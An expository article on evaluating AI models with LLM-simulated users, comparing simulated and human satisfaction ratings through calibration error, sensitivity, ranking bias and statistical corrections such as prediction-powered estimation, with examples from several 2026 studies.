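The calibration error in the index comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who adapted a measure used to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sort tasks into groups by difficulty, compare the assistant's success rate with simulated users and with people in each group, and average the absolute differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b \, |p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{human}}(b)|$$

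Here $p_{\text{sim}}(b)$ and $p_{\text{human}}(b)$ are the success rates in difficulty group $b$, and $w_b$ is the group's share of the total.

Calibration error catches errors that cancel out in an overall average. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the assistant's overall success rates with simulated customers and with people in the United States were only 4.8 points apart, because the simulated customers made the hardest tasks look too hard and some moderate ones too easy. The calibration error was 15.1 points.

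The error also depends on whom the simulated users are meant to represent. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The model that plays the user matters too. GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

Some of the calibration error is due to chance, because Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o's runs both to sort the tasks and to supply the simulated success rates. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting tasks according to the assistant's average success across all their simulated users, so the model they are testing has little effect on how a task is sorted.

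Calibration error is calculated from absolute differences, which can't cancel out, so even groups of people show some error when compared with each other. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, that error was 8.1 points. GPT-4o's 9.6 is close to this human baseline, while GPT-3.5-turbo's 33.9 is far above it.

Both versions measure task success, but the same approach would work for satisfaction. In the invented data, Flat's ratings match people's on the three easiest tasks but are one point higher on the middle two and two points higher on the hardest three. The average gap of +1.0 hides this pattern, which matters to a developer looking for bad service.

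### Do ratings fall as far as people's?

Sensitivity compares how much simulated and human ratings change between a good assistant and a bad one:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{good}} - \bar{s}_{\text{bad}}}{\bar{h}_{\text{good}} - \bar{h}_{\text{bad}}}$$

A sensitivity of 1 means that simulated ratings fall as much as people's, and 0 means that they don't fall at all. Between the three easiest and three hardest tasks, Lenient has a sensitivity of 1 despite its bias, while Flat has a sensitivity of 0.

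In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google (2026) built a deliberately bad shopping assistant to study how people react to bad service. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants looked for clothes and shoes. About four in five conversations were with a helpful assistant. The rest were with the bad one, which had a weakened product search and instructions to misread requests slightly, ask irrelevant questions and interrupt with "fun facts". When a customer asked about black heels for a wedding, for example, it asked whether they planned to dance the night away.

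After each conversation, participants reviewed it and ticked how they had felt at each turn. They reported satisfaction at 38% of turns with the good assistant and 23% with the bad one, while frustration rose from 6% of turns with the good assistant to 16% with the bad one.

A language model that read the human conversations also rated the good assistant higher. It exaggerated the difference, mostly by recording more satisfaction and less frustration with the good assistant than people had reported. So a model's ratings can drop more than people's when the assistant is worse, whereas a model that always answered 4 would show no drop. The size of the exaggeration is uncertain because participants ticked boxes while the model scored satisfaction from 1 to 5, and comparing the two requires choosing which scores count as "satisfied".

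Meshi and colleagues then had three kinds of simulated user talk to both assistants. The first had only a prompt, the second also saw three similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was a model trained further on human conversations. In the hardest test, the second and third kinds had access only to human conversations with the good assistant before being tested on the bad one. The table gives the KS statistic between each kind and people, where a lower value means a closer match. The last column compares two groups of people who both used the good assistant.

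| Behaviour with the bad assistant | Prompt only | With examples | Further training | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.033 |
| Words written | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.045 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.095 |

The simulated users with human data reacted much more like people. They became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, even though they had never seen the bad assistant before. The simulated user with only a prompt adapted least, even though it had been instructed to leave if it felt too annoyed. All three were still easy to recognise, and a classifier trained to tell human and simulated conversations apart did so with 99% accuracy.

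The experiment doesn't show whether simulated users' own satisfaction ratings fall as far as people's, because the simulated users weren't asked for ratings. The reading model inferred their satisfaction from what they wrote. A simulated user could complain throughout the conversation and still give a 4 in the survey, or stay polite and give a 2.

The reading model was also poor at telling which participants were satisfied. Meshi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two raters put everything in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The model's agreement with participants on satisfaction was about 0.165. Human readers did no better, at 0.155, but the model and the human readers agreed with each other at 0.579. A developer who checked a model only against human readers would therefore conclude that it works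 quite well, without learning that both were poor at judging participants' satisfaction.

### When a bias changes the ranking

Many developers care less about the level of satisfaction than about which of two assistants is better. If people's ratings put assistant A ahead of assistant B by $\Delta$, and simulated users overrate them by $b_A$ and $b_B$, the simulated lead is

$$\Delta_{\text{sim}} = \Delta + b_A - b_B$$

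An equal bias cancels. The order reverses when the simulated users overrate B by more than they overrate A and the difference is larger than A's true lead. In this invented example, the average bias is 0.7 points in both simulated rows:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.6 | 3.4 | A by 0.2 |
| Simulated users, +0.7 for both | 4.3 | 4.1 | A by 0.2 |
| Simulated users, +0.5 for A and +0.9 for B | 4.1 | 4.3 | B by 0.2 |

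A study of assistant A alone would find a smaller bias in the last row than in the row above it. A developer might reasonably prefer the simulated users in the last row for that reason, and would then pick the wrong assistant.

The bias is probably unequal across assistants. A model may give higher ratings to an assistant from its own family, or to the one that reports success most cheerfully. A rater like Flat overrates bad assistants more than good ones, which shrinks the better assistant's lead. With a sensitivity of 0.25, A's lead of 0.2 would fall to 0.05. The order would still be right on average, but random variation could easily hide it.

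Comparisons are least reliable when the two options are similar in quality. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites work by Brocai and Becker in which disagreements were concentrated among such pairs. It also cites a proof that a model's bias can change rankings even when its individual verdicts are very accurate.

Using several models does not necessarily solve this, because they often make the same mistakes. In the study's comparisons, a majority vote of five models did no better than the best single one. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people test the assistants on a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. The developer then reports whether the ranking stays the same.

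### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Rankings that are accurate for a population can also be nearly useless for its individual members. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models without knowing which was which. Each person did this up to four times, on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They then ranked the models.

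GPT-4o played a digital twin of each person, using their background, values and own description of how an AI should behave. In one version, the twin held its own conversations with the four models. In the other, it read the person's conversations and ranked the models based on those. Kirk and colleagues compared 1,855 sets of rankings. As a human baseline, they compared the ranking each person gave directly with one derived from the same person's ratings of the four models.

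| | Twin held its own conversations | Twin read the person's | Person compared with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall preferences | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Average Kendall's τ | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Picked the person's favourite (25% by chance) | 32.3% | 40.1% | 68.8% |

Four models make six pairs. A τ of 0.11 means that the twin put about 56% of pairs in the same order as its person, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Across more than 11,000 pairs, that small advantage is still enough to show which models people generally prefer, as long as the errors don't consistently favour one model.

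Twins that held their own conversations ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time, and the model listed last as the best only 7.2% of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order in every trial, so this bias added noise to individual rankings but mostly cancelled out in the overall results. If the same model had always been listed first, it could well have ranked best overall.

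The correlations near 1 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they rest on only four models. Two of these had extra training on people's preferences, and people clearly liked them better than the other two. A twin that rated those two above the others would get a high correlation even if it could not tell which of them people preferred. The twins that were given people's conversations had the higher correlation, 0.99, but put the top two in the wrong order. People's average ratings of those two were only about 1.5 points apart on a 100-point scale.

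The individual results may slightly understate how well the twins did. The human baseline compares two answers that a person gave in the same sitting, and a person who returned a week later would probably be less consistent. Twins that held their own conversations also ranked different replies from those their person had seen, which may be why they did worse than the twins that read the originals. Even so, 0.22 is well short of 0.57. Kirk and colleagues describe their twins as a widely used but fairly basic design, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer twins may do better.

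The comparison covers preferences between models, not levels of satisfaction, so a twin could rank all four models correctly and still rate every one far too highly.

### Predicting one user's satisfaction

Individual judgements are just as hard to predict when the question is only whether someone was satisfied. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 computer scientists as they used a tool that writes research reports. The tool reads papers the user has chosen, infers a profile of the user's interests, suggests ways to tailor the report and writes it. Participants made 1,044 judgements and were satisfied in 73% of them. Their complaints included profiles that used the wrong terms for their field, suggestions that were too narrow and reports that were too vague.

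Balepur and colleagues then asked four language models to predict which items a user had liked. The models saw the same material as the user, plus a definition of the possible fault and six examples. For each item a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one chosen for its similar style to the disliked item. A model that always guessed "liked" would therefore be right about two-thirds of the time but miss every complaint. None of the four models was significantly more accurate than that.

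The test was demanding because the items were similar, so the models could not rely on style. It could also have missed a modest advantage, because it had 21 users and corrected strictly for multiple comparisons. Balepur and colleagues accept that another prompt or a specially trained model might succeed, though changing the number of examples made little difference.

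## How to correct inflated ratings

If simulated users rate an assistant 0.7 points higher than people do, its developer can rewrite the prompt, collect the rating differently, or switch to a more realistic simulated user. These remedies sometimes help, but none guarantees accurate ratings. A more dependable method is to have people do a sample of the same tasks and use their ratings to correct the simulated average, though this saves less human effort than developers might hope.

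### Asking for a more difficult customer

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be harder to please. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 τ-bench tasks, half about flights and half about online orders. They based a persona prompt on the differences they had found between simulated users and people, and used it to tell the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

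The model became less like a person overall. Its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

| Share of the customer's messages (or words, where stated) | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words that came in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotional language | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
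| Changes of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Long dashes | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

The persona prompt made the model less polite and slower to give details. But it also made the model express uncertainty twice as often as people did and use emotional language less often than before, even though the prompt asked for frustration. The score for reacting to errors, which combines emotional language, changes of approach and accusatory language, fell from 73.6 to 50.1. The first two parts would average about 68 with the persona prompt, so accusatory language had probably moved far from the human rate as well. The published figures don't show whether the simulated customer had become too accusatory or not accusatory enough.

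The assistant's success rate with simulated users also became a worse predictor of its success with people, as the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. A developer who checked only politeness would have thought the prompt had worked. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether the prompt changed the satisfaction ratings. They tried only one such prompt on one model and don't conclude that prompting can't work.

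### How a corrected average can mislead

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen tried a similar fix on the matchmaking conversations. The new prompt told the model playing a parent that it could be uninterested or impatient, give perfunctory answers, avoid the topic or not reply. The table shows how many stages closer to a purchase the simulated messages were than the real ones.

| | Standard prompt | Permission to lose interest |
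|---|---|---|
| Parents who did not buy | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Parents who bought | +0.09 | −0.19 |
| Average | +0.24 | −0.04 |

The average came close to zero because the errors for the two groups now had opposite signs and nearly cancelled out. The difference between the groups barely changed (0.30 before and 0.29 after). Chen concludes that the model had learned to simulate parents losing interest, but had not learned which parents should do so.

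That may be too harsh. Nobody told the model which parents would buy, so even an ideal simulator would show a difference between buyers and non-buyers. With the full data's mix of the two groups, the average bias under the new prompt would be about +0.02. The prompt may have worked quite well for simulating the parents as a group, though it would still mislead a company that wanted to know which parents it was losing.

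With satisfaction ratings, a corrected average can hide something worse. Suppose half of the conversations at Ruth's shop go well and half go badly, and the developer tells the simulated users to be stricter. These figures are invented:

| | Went well | Went badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Simulated users | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Simulated users told to be stricter | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

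The stricter prompt lowers every rating by 0.8 points, which closes the average satisfaction gap between simulated users and people. But the simulated users now underrate good service by 0.7 points and overrate bad service by the same amount. Their ratings still fall by only 0.6 points when service is bad, while people's fall by 2.

The gap is zero only for this mix of conversations. If an update made three-quarters of them go badly, people's average rating would fall to 2.9 and the strict simulated users' average to 3.25. A developer should therefore check the gap separately for good and bad conversations, using tasks that were not used to write the prompt.

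### Getting the rating in another way

A developer can also ask the model to answer in its own words instead of with a number, then use software to convert the answer into a rating. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* uses this method.

Suppose the model playing Ruth writes that the refund was sorted out but she had to repeat herself. The software compares the comment's meaning with a reference statement for each point on the scale. The similarities for ratings 1 to 5 might be 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.60. One simple conversion subtracts the lowest similarity from each, then divides each result by their total, which gives the five ratings probabilities of 0%, 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. The expected rating is 3.7. Because each comment produces a spread of ratings, the results are less likely to cluster on a single number.

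Raising the temperature to make the model's output more random is not a good substitute. When GPT-4o was asked directly for a purchase-intent rating in the same paper, the average stayed between 2.95 and 2.97 at both a low and a high temperature, whether the product appeared as text or as an image.

However, converting comments into ratings could make inflated satisfaction ratings worse. The twins in the Rufus experiment wrote glowing comments but mostly gave a 4, so converting those comments might well produce more 5s. The method addresses a narrow range of answers, not leniency. To test it, researchers could convert people's comments too and check whether the results match the ratings those people chose. If they do, the conversion works, and any remaining gap between simulated users' and people's ratings comes from what the simulated users wrote.

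A simpler way to avoid the scale is to ask a yes-or-no question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, human judges and a simulated user decided whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed in 72 of 89 conversations. The simulated user was slightly stricter, accepting 71 answers while the human judges accepted 74.

The simulated user agreed with people in 72 of 89 conversations, two fewer than if it had accepted every answer. It accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people rejected, and rejected 10 that people accepted. In six of those 10, the answer seemed satisfactory but conflicted with a condition the simulated user had been given. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so its total was about right, with 71 answers accepted compared with 74 for people. A developer who had seen inflated ratings elsewhere and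 corrected these downwards would have made the total less accurate.

### Choosing between two options

Asking for comparisons instead of ratings could help, because a model that overrates two assistants equally can still pick the better one. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) tested simulated comparisons of visual designs in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, using 29 studies that organisations had run on UXtweak, a user-research platform where all three authors work. In these studies, 2,073 people had completed 78 tasks that involved choosing between versions of designs such as app screens, menus and illustrations.

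When GPT-4.1 simulated the same audiences, its most popular design matched people's in 53% of tasks. GPT-5.2's matched in 65%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Lowering the randomness setting or using different kinds of persona made little difference. The simulated votes were usually more evenly divided than the real ones, so the model tended to miss clear favourites.

A model may be better at comparing conversations than designs, which depend on visual taste. The digital twins in the PRISM-X experiment reproduced people's overall preferences between four language models well. They also favoured whichever model came first in the list, so a developer should show the options in every order. Comparisons don't measure how satisfied customers are, however.

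### Using a separate rater

Having a separate model rate the conversation removes any bias the simulated user has towards its own side. Dou and colleagues tested five models as raters on conversations held by people, and chose GPT-4o. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for maths tutoring and 0.89 for writing documents, after ratings were averaged within 27 groups of conversations. They found no sign that any of the five favoured the assistant running on the same model. GPT-4o rated its own tutoring highest, but three of the other raters also rated GPT-4o's highest.

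The paper's unadjusted averages give some idea of whether the ratings were too high, which those correlations don't show. For six assistants, the averages include both people's ratings and GPT-4o's ratings of conversations with simulated users. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4o's satisfaction ratings for these six averaged 0.57 points higher than people's for tutoring and 0.29 points higher for documents, or about 6% and 3% of the scale. The comparison is rough because people and simulated users worked on different sets of problems and topics.

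The gap also varied widely between assistants. For tutoring, it ranged from −0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B to +1.00 for GPT-4o mini, though the six assistants ranked in the same order in both sets of ratings. For documents, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average human rating but the second-lowest average simulated rating. Subtracting the average gap from every assistant's rating would not have corrected this difference in ranking.

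### Building a more realistic simulated user

Dou and colleagues also gave their simulated users detailed profiles. GPT-4o read each person's conversation and recorded what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they dealt with the assistant. The profiles included spelling, message length and how often the person asked for clarification.

| | Without a profile | With the best profile | People |
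|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message, tutoring | 89.5 | 23.5 | 15.5 |
| Words per message, documents | 123.9 | 58.2 | 32.6 |
| Correlation with people's ratings, 27 groups, tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 | – |
| Correlation with people's ratings, 27 groups, documents | 0.55 | 0.70 | – |
| Correlation for single conversations, tutoring | 0.27 | 0.36 | – |
| Correlation for single conversations, documents | 0.31 | 0.33 | – |

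Profiles helped much more with groups of conversations than with single ones. More detail wasn't always better. For tutoring, a profile of only how the person interacted worked better than the full profile, and models followed each instruction about interaction less reliably as the profile grew.

Some of the improvement may come from information that a developer would not normally have. Each profile describes how a person expressed emotion during a conversation, and the simulated user then repeats that conversation with the same assistant. If a poor tutor had frustrated someone, the profile might describe a frustrated user, and the simulated conversation would go badly partly for that reason. A fairer test would use the profile from a person's conversation with one assistant to predict their rating of another.

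Training is a more expensive way to make simulated users realistic. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8B on the users' side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT, which took 227 hours on four graphics processors. Its opening messages were about as varied as those of real users. When it replaced GPT-4o as the user in coding and maths conversations, the assistant's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The lower rate may be more realistic, but the fall alone doesn't prove this, because a confused simulated user would also make the assistant fail.

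In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the feelings and opinions behind a person's response. For a news story, the model might first write that the reader feels sympathy for the victims and opposes the policy, and then write the comment. A second model scores these predictions against the person's actual response, and training rewards the accurate ones. This is meant to keep the simulated user from copying features of someone's style, such as emojis, while getting their opinion wrong.

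HumanLM did better than the best alternative on all six datasets, by 16.3% on average. The improvement was smallest on conversations with AI assistants (4.3%), and the scores were still low, averaging 13.2 out of 100. In a separate test, 111 people each wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with simulated ones. About 56% found HumanLM's response mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45% for the best alternative.

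Neither project trained its model to give satisfaction ratings, and Zhou and colleagues found that both did poorly when asked for them. Rating agreement was 67.4 out of 100 for UserLM-8B and 61.6 for a version of HumanLM trained on Reddit opinions. The general models in the study's main comparison scored between 72.1 and 78.3. Customer service was a new kind of task for both trained models, but developers would often use such models on new kinds of tasks too.

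*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* trains a simulated user to give ratings. Before each message, the simulated user writes private thoughts about the assistant's last reply and a score from 1 to 5. In the training conversations, people criticised the assistant in about 14% of their messages and praised it in about 1%, so training on them is unlikely to teach the model to thank the assistant constantly.

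The trained models' ratings correlated with the reference ratings at 0.39 to 0.45, compared with 0.37 to 0.42 for prompted models of the same sizes. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.49 without this training, but it had also produced the reference ratings by reading the conversations. The trained models' small improvement therefore partly reflects better prediction of Gemini's judgement.

### Correcting the average with a human sample

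In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of making simulated answers trustworthy. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers are similar in one setting, then rely on simulated answers in another. All the remedies so far depend on heuristic validation. In statistical calibration, researchers use a human sample to measure the error in the simulated answers, then remove that error from the estimate.

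Even if a model's answers are similar to people's, using them can bias a study's results, because small errors can be related to whatever the researchers are studying. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but using them in place of people's labels gave an estimate off by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

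Let $h$ be a person's rating and $s$ a simulated user's rating on the same task. The average human rating is the average simulated rating plus the average difference between them:

$$E[h] = E[s] + E[h - s]$$

Simulated users can supply the first average cheaply, over as many tasks as the developer likes. The second needs people, but only on a sample of the tasks. With $N$ simulated ratings and $n$ paired tasks, the prediction-powered estimate is

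$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{s}_N + (\bar{h}_n - \bar{s}_n)$$

Suppose Ruth's shop runs simulated users on 2,000 tasks and gets an average of 4.4. On another 100 tasks, chosen at random from the same pool, people give an average of 3.6 and simulated users give 4.3:

$$\hat{\theta} = 4.4 + (3.6 - 4.3) = 3.7$$

The estimate is slightly higher than people's own average of 3.6 because it adjusts for differences between the tasks. The simulated users gave 4.3 on the paired tasks but 4.4 on the rest, which suggests that the 100 paired tasks happened to be a little less satisfying than usual. The shop doesn't need to know whether the 0.7-point gap comes from sycophancy, easier conversations or a habit of answering 4.

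### How much the simulated ratings add

The corrected estimate is only worth the trouble if it is more precise than the average of the 100 human ratings. Let $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviations of the human and simulated ratings, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them across tasks. If the 2,000 tasks are separate from the 100, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_s^2 - 2\rho\sigma_h\sigma_s}{n}}$$

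Say the standard deviations are 1.0 for people and 0.6 for simulated users. People's ratings alone have a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.100$. With a correlation of 0.3, the corrected estimate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36}{2000} + \frac{1 + 0.36 - 0.36}{100}} = 0.101$$

The 2,000 simulated ratings made the estimate very slightly less precise. When the two sets of ratings are weakly related, subtracting one from the other can add at least as much noise as it removes.

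Hullman and colleagues describe an improved version that gives the simulated ratings a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{h}_n - \lambda(\bar{s}_n - \bar{s}_N) \qquad\quad \lambda_{\text{best}} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_s}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}$$

A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulated users. The best weight depends on the correlation, which the shop can estimate from its 100 pairs. The last column shows how many human ratings would give the same precision without the simulated users.

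| Correlation | Standard error, weight of 1 | Standard error, best weight | Estimate, best weight | Equivalent human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 3.60 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.101 | 0.096 | 3.65 | 109 |
| 0.6 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 3.70 | 152 |
| 0.8 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 3.73 | 256 |

Correlations of 0.6 or more seem optimistic for single conversations. Dou and colleagues measured rank correlations below 0.4, even with the best profile. Gains in other fields have been similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, which made the results as precise as those from at most 11,275 people. Another study, with 100 human answers, gained up to 14%.

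At these correlations, recruiting more people may be cheaper than running simulated users. Dou and colleagues paid 6.50 dollars for each human conversation about a document and about 10 cents for each simulated one. At those prices, 2,000 simulated conversations would cost the shop about 200 dollars. With a correlation of 0.3, they would add as much precision as nine more people, who would cost about 60 dollars. Even an unlimited number of simulated users would only give the shop the precision of 110 human ratings.

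The uncorrected average has a standard error of only 0.013, much smaller than that of any of these estimates, but its 95% confidence interval, 4.37 to 4.43, is far from people's average. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) explains that extra simulated answers reduce only the uncertainty about how the model would respond.

### More models or more human answers?

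*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's value by the number of random people that a poll would need to match the average accuracy of the model's predictions. By this measure, the shop's uncorrected simulated users would be worth about two people, because a bias of 0.7 points gives about the same squared error as the average rating from two people, if people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

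Models did better on opinion polls, but combining them added little. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, each of 16 models was as informative as a sample of 7 to 49 respondents. All 16 combined were only as informative as 50 respondents, because they mostly made the same mistakes. On a larger set of older surveys, when the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between several simulated users is therefore poor evidence that their ratings are right.

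Giving the model real survey results helped much more than combining it with other models. On a set of weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents by itself and 33 when combined with 12 other models. Adding the real results for three other questions from the same survey to its prompt raised this to 39, and adding half the survey raised it to 51. A developer could try the same with satisfaction surveys, for example by giving the model people's average answers about efficiency before asking it to predict their overall rating.

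Ratings of an earlier version of the assistant may also be useful. Suppose people gave the shop's old assistant 3.6, while simulated users give the old one 4.3 and the new one 4.5. Adding the simulated improvement to the human rating gives

$$3.6 + (4.5 - 4.3) = 3.8$$

The adjustment works if the simulated users are about equally lenient towards both versions. Bang and colleagues show how far it can fail. If the model's errors on the two versions are usually the same size and have a correlation of 0.8, the adjusted prediction is equivalent to a survey with 2.5 times as many respondents as the unadjusted one. If the correlation is below 0.5, the adjustment makes the prediction less accurate.

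### What the correction assumes

The 100 paired tasks must be a random sample of the tasks the shop cares about. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a satisfaction gap of 0.2 points, and half are hard, with a gap of 1.2, so the average gap is 0.7. If participants could choose their tasks and all chose easy ones, the shop would subtract only 0.2 instead of 0.7 and arrive at a rating of about 4.2.

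The shop can sample some kinds of task more heavily than others, as long as it knows the odds of selection. It could give people half of the hard tasks and a tenth of the easy ones, then count each hard task twice and each easy one ten times when it calculates the correction. Hullman and colleagues call this design-based supervised learning. They also describe plug-in correction, in which researchers use the human sample to predict the error for each kind of task and subtract it from the simulated ratings. This helps when the mix of tasks changes. If hard tasks rose from 50% to 70% of the total, the average gap in this example would rise from 0.7 to 0.9.

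The people in the sample must also resemble the shop's real customers. If they are paid participants playing Ruth, the corrected rating estimates what other paid participants would say, not what real customers would say.

The shop should not use the same 100 ratings to improve the simulated user and to correct it, because the improved version would look unusually accurate on those tasks. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) examines how to divide a small human sample between training and correction. With as few as 100 human responses, its corrected estimates came within 5% of the right answer. But the method's guarantee covers only averages, so the shop still couldn't trust the simulated rating of a single conversation.

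Comparing two assistants requires a sample of human ratings for each, since simulated users may be more lenient towards one of them. With 100 paired tasks per assistant and a correlation of 0.3, the difference between the two corrected ratings has a standard error of about 0.14, so a test at the 5% significance level could easily miss a real lead of 0.2 points. The shop would need about 360 paired tasks per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) advises researchers to abandon simulated answers if the estimated bias is as large as the effect they are looking for. Here, the relevant bias is the difference in how leniently simulated users rate the two assistants.

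The shop should measure the gap again whenever it changes the assistant, the model playing the customer, the prompt or the survey, or starts serving a different group of customers. A small check will detect only large changes. For example, if the differences between paired ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a new sample of 25 tasks would reliably detect a change in the gap only if it were well over 0.4 points.
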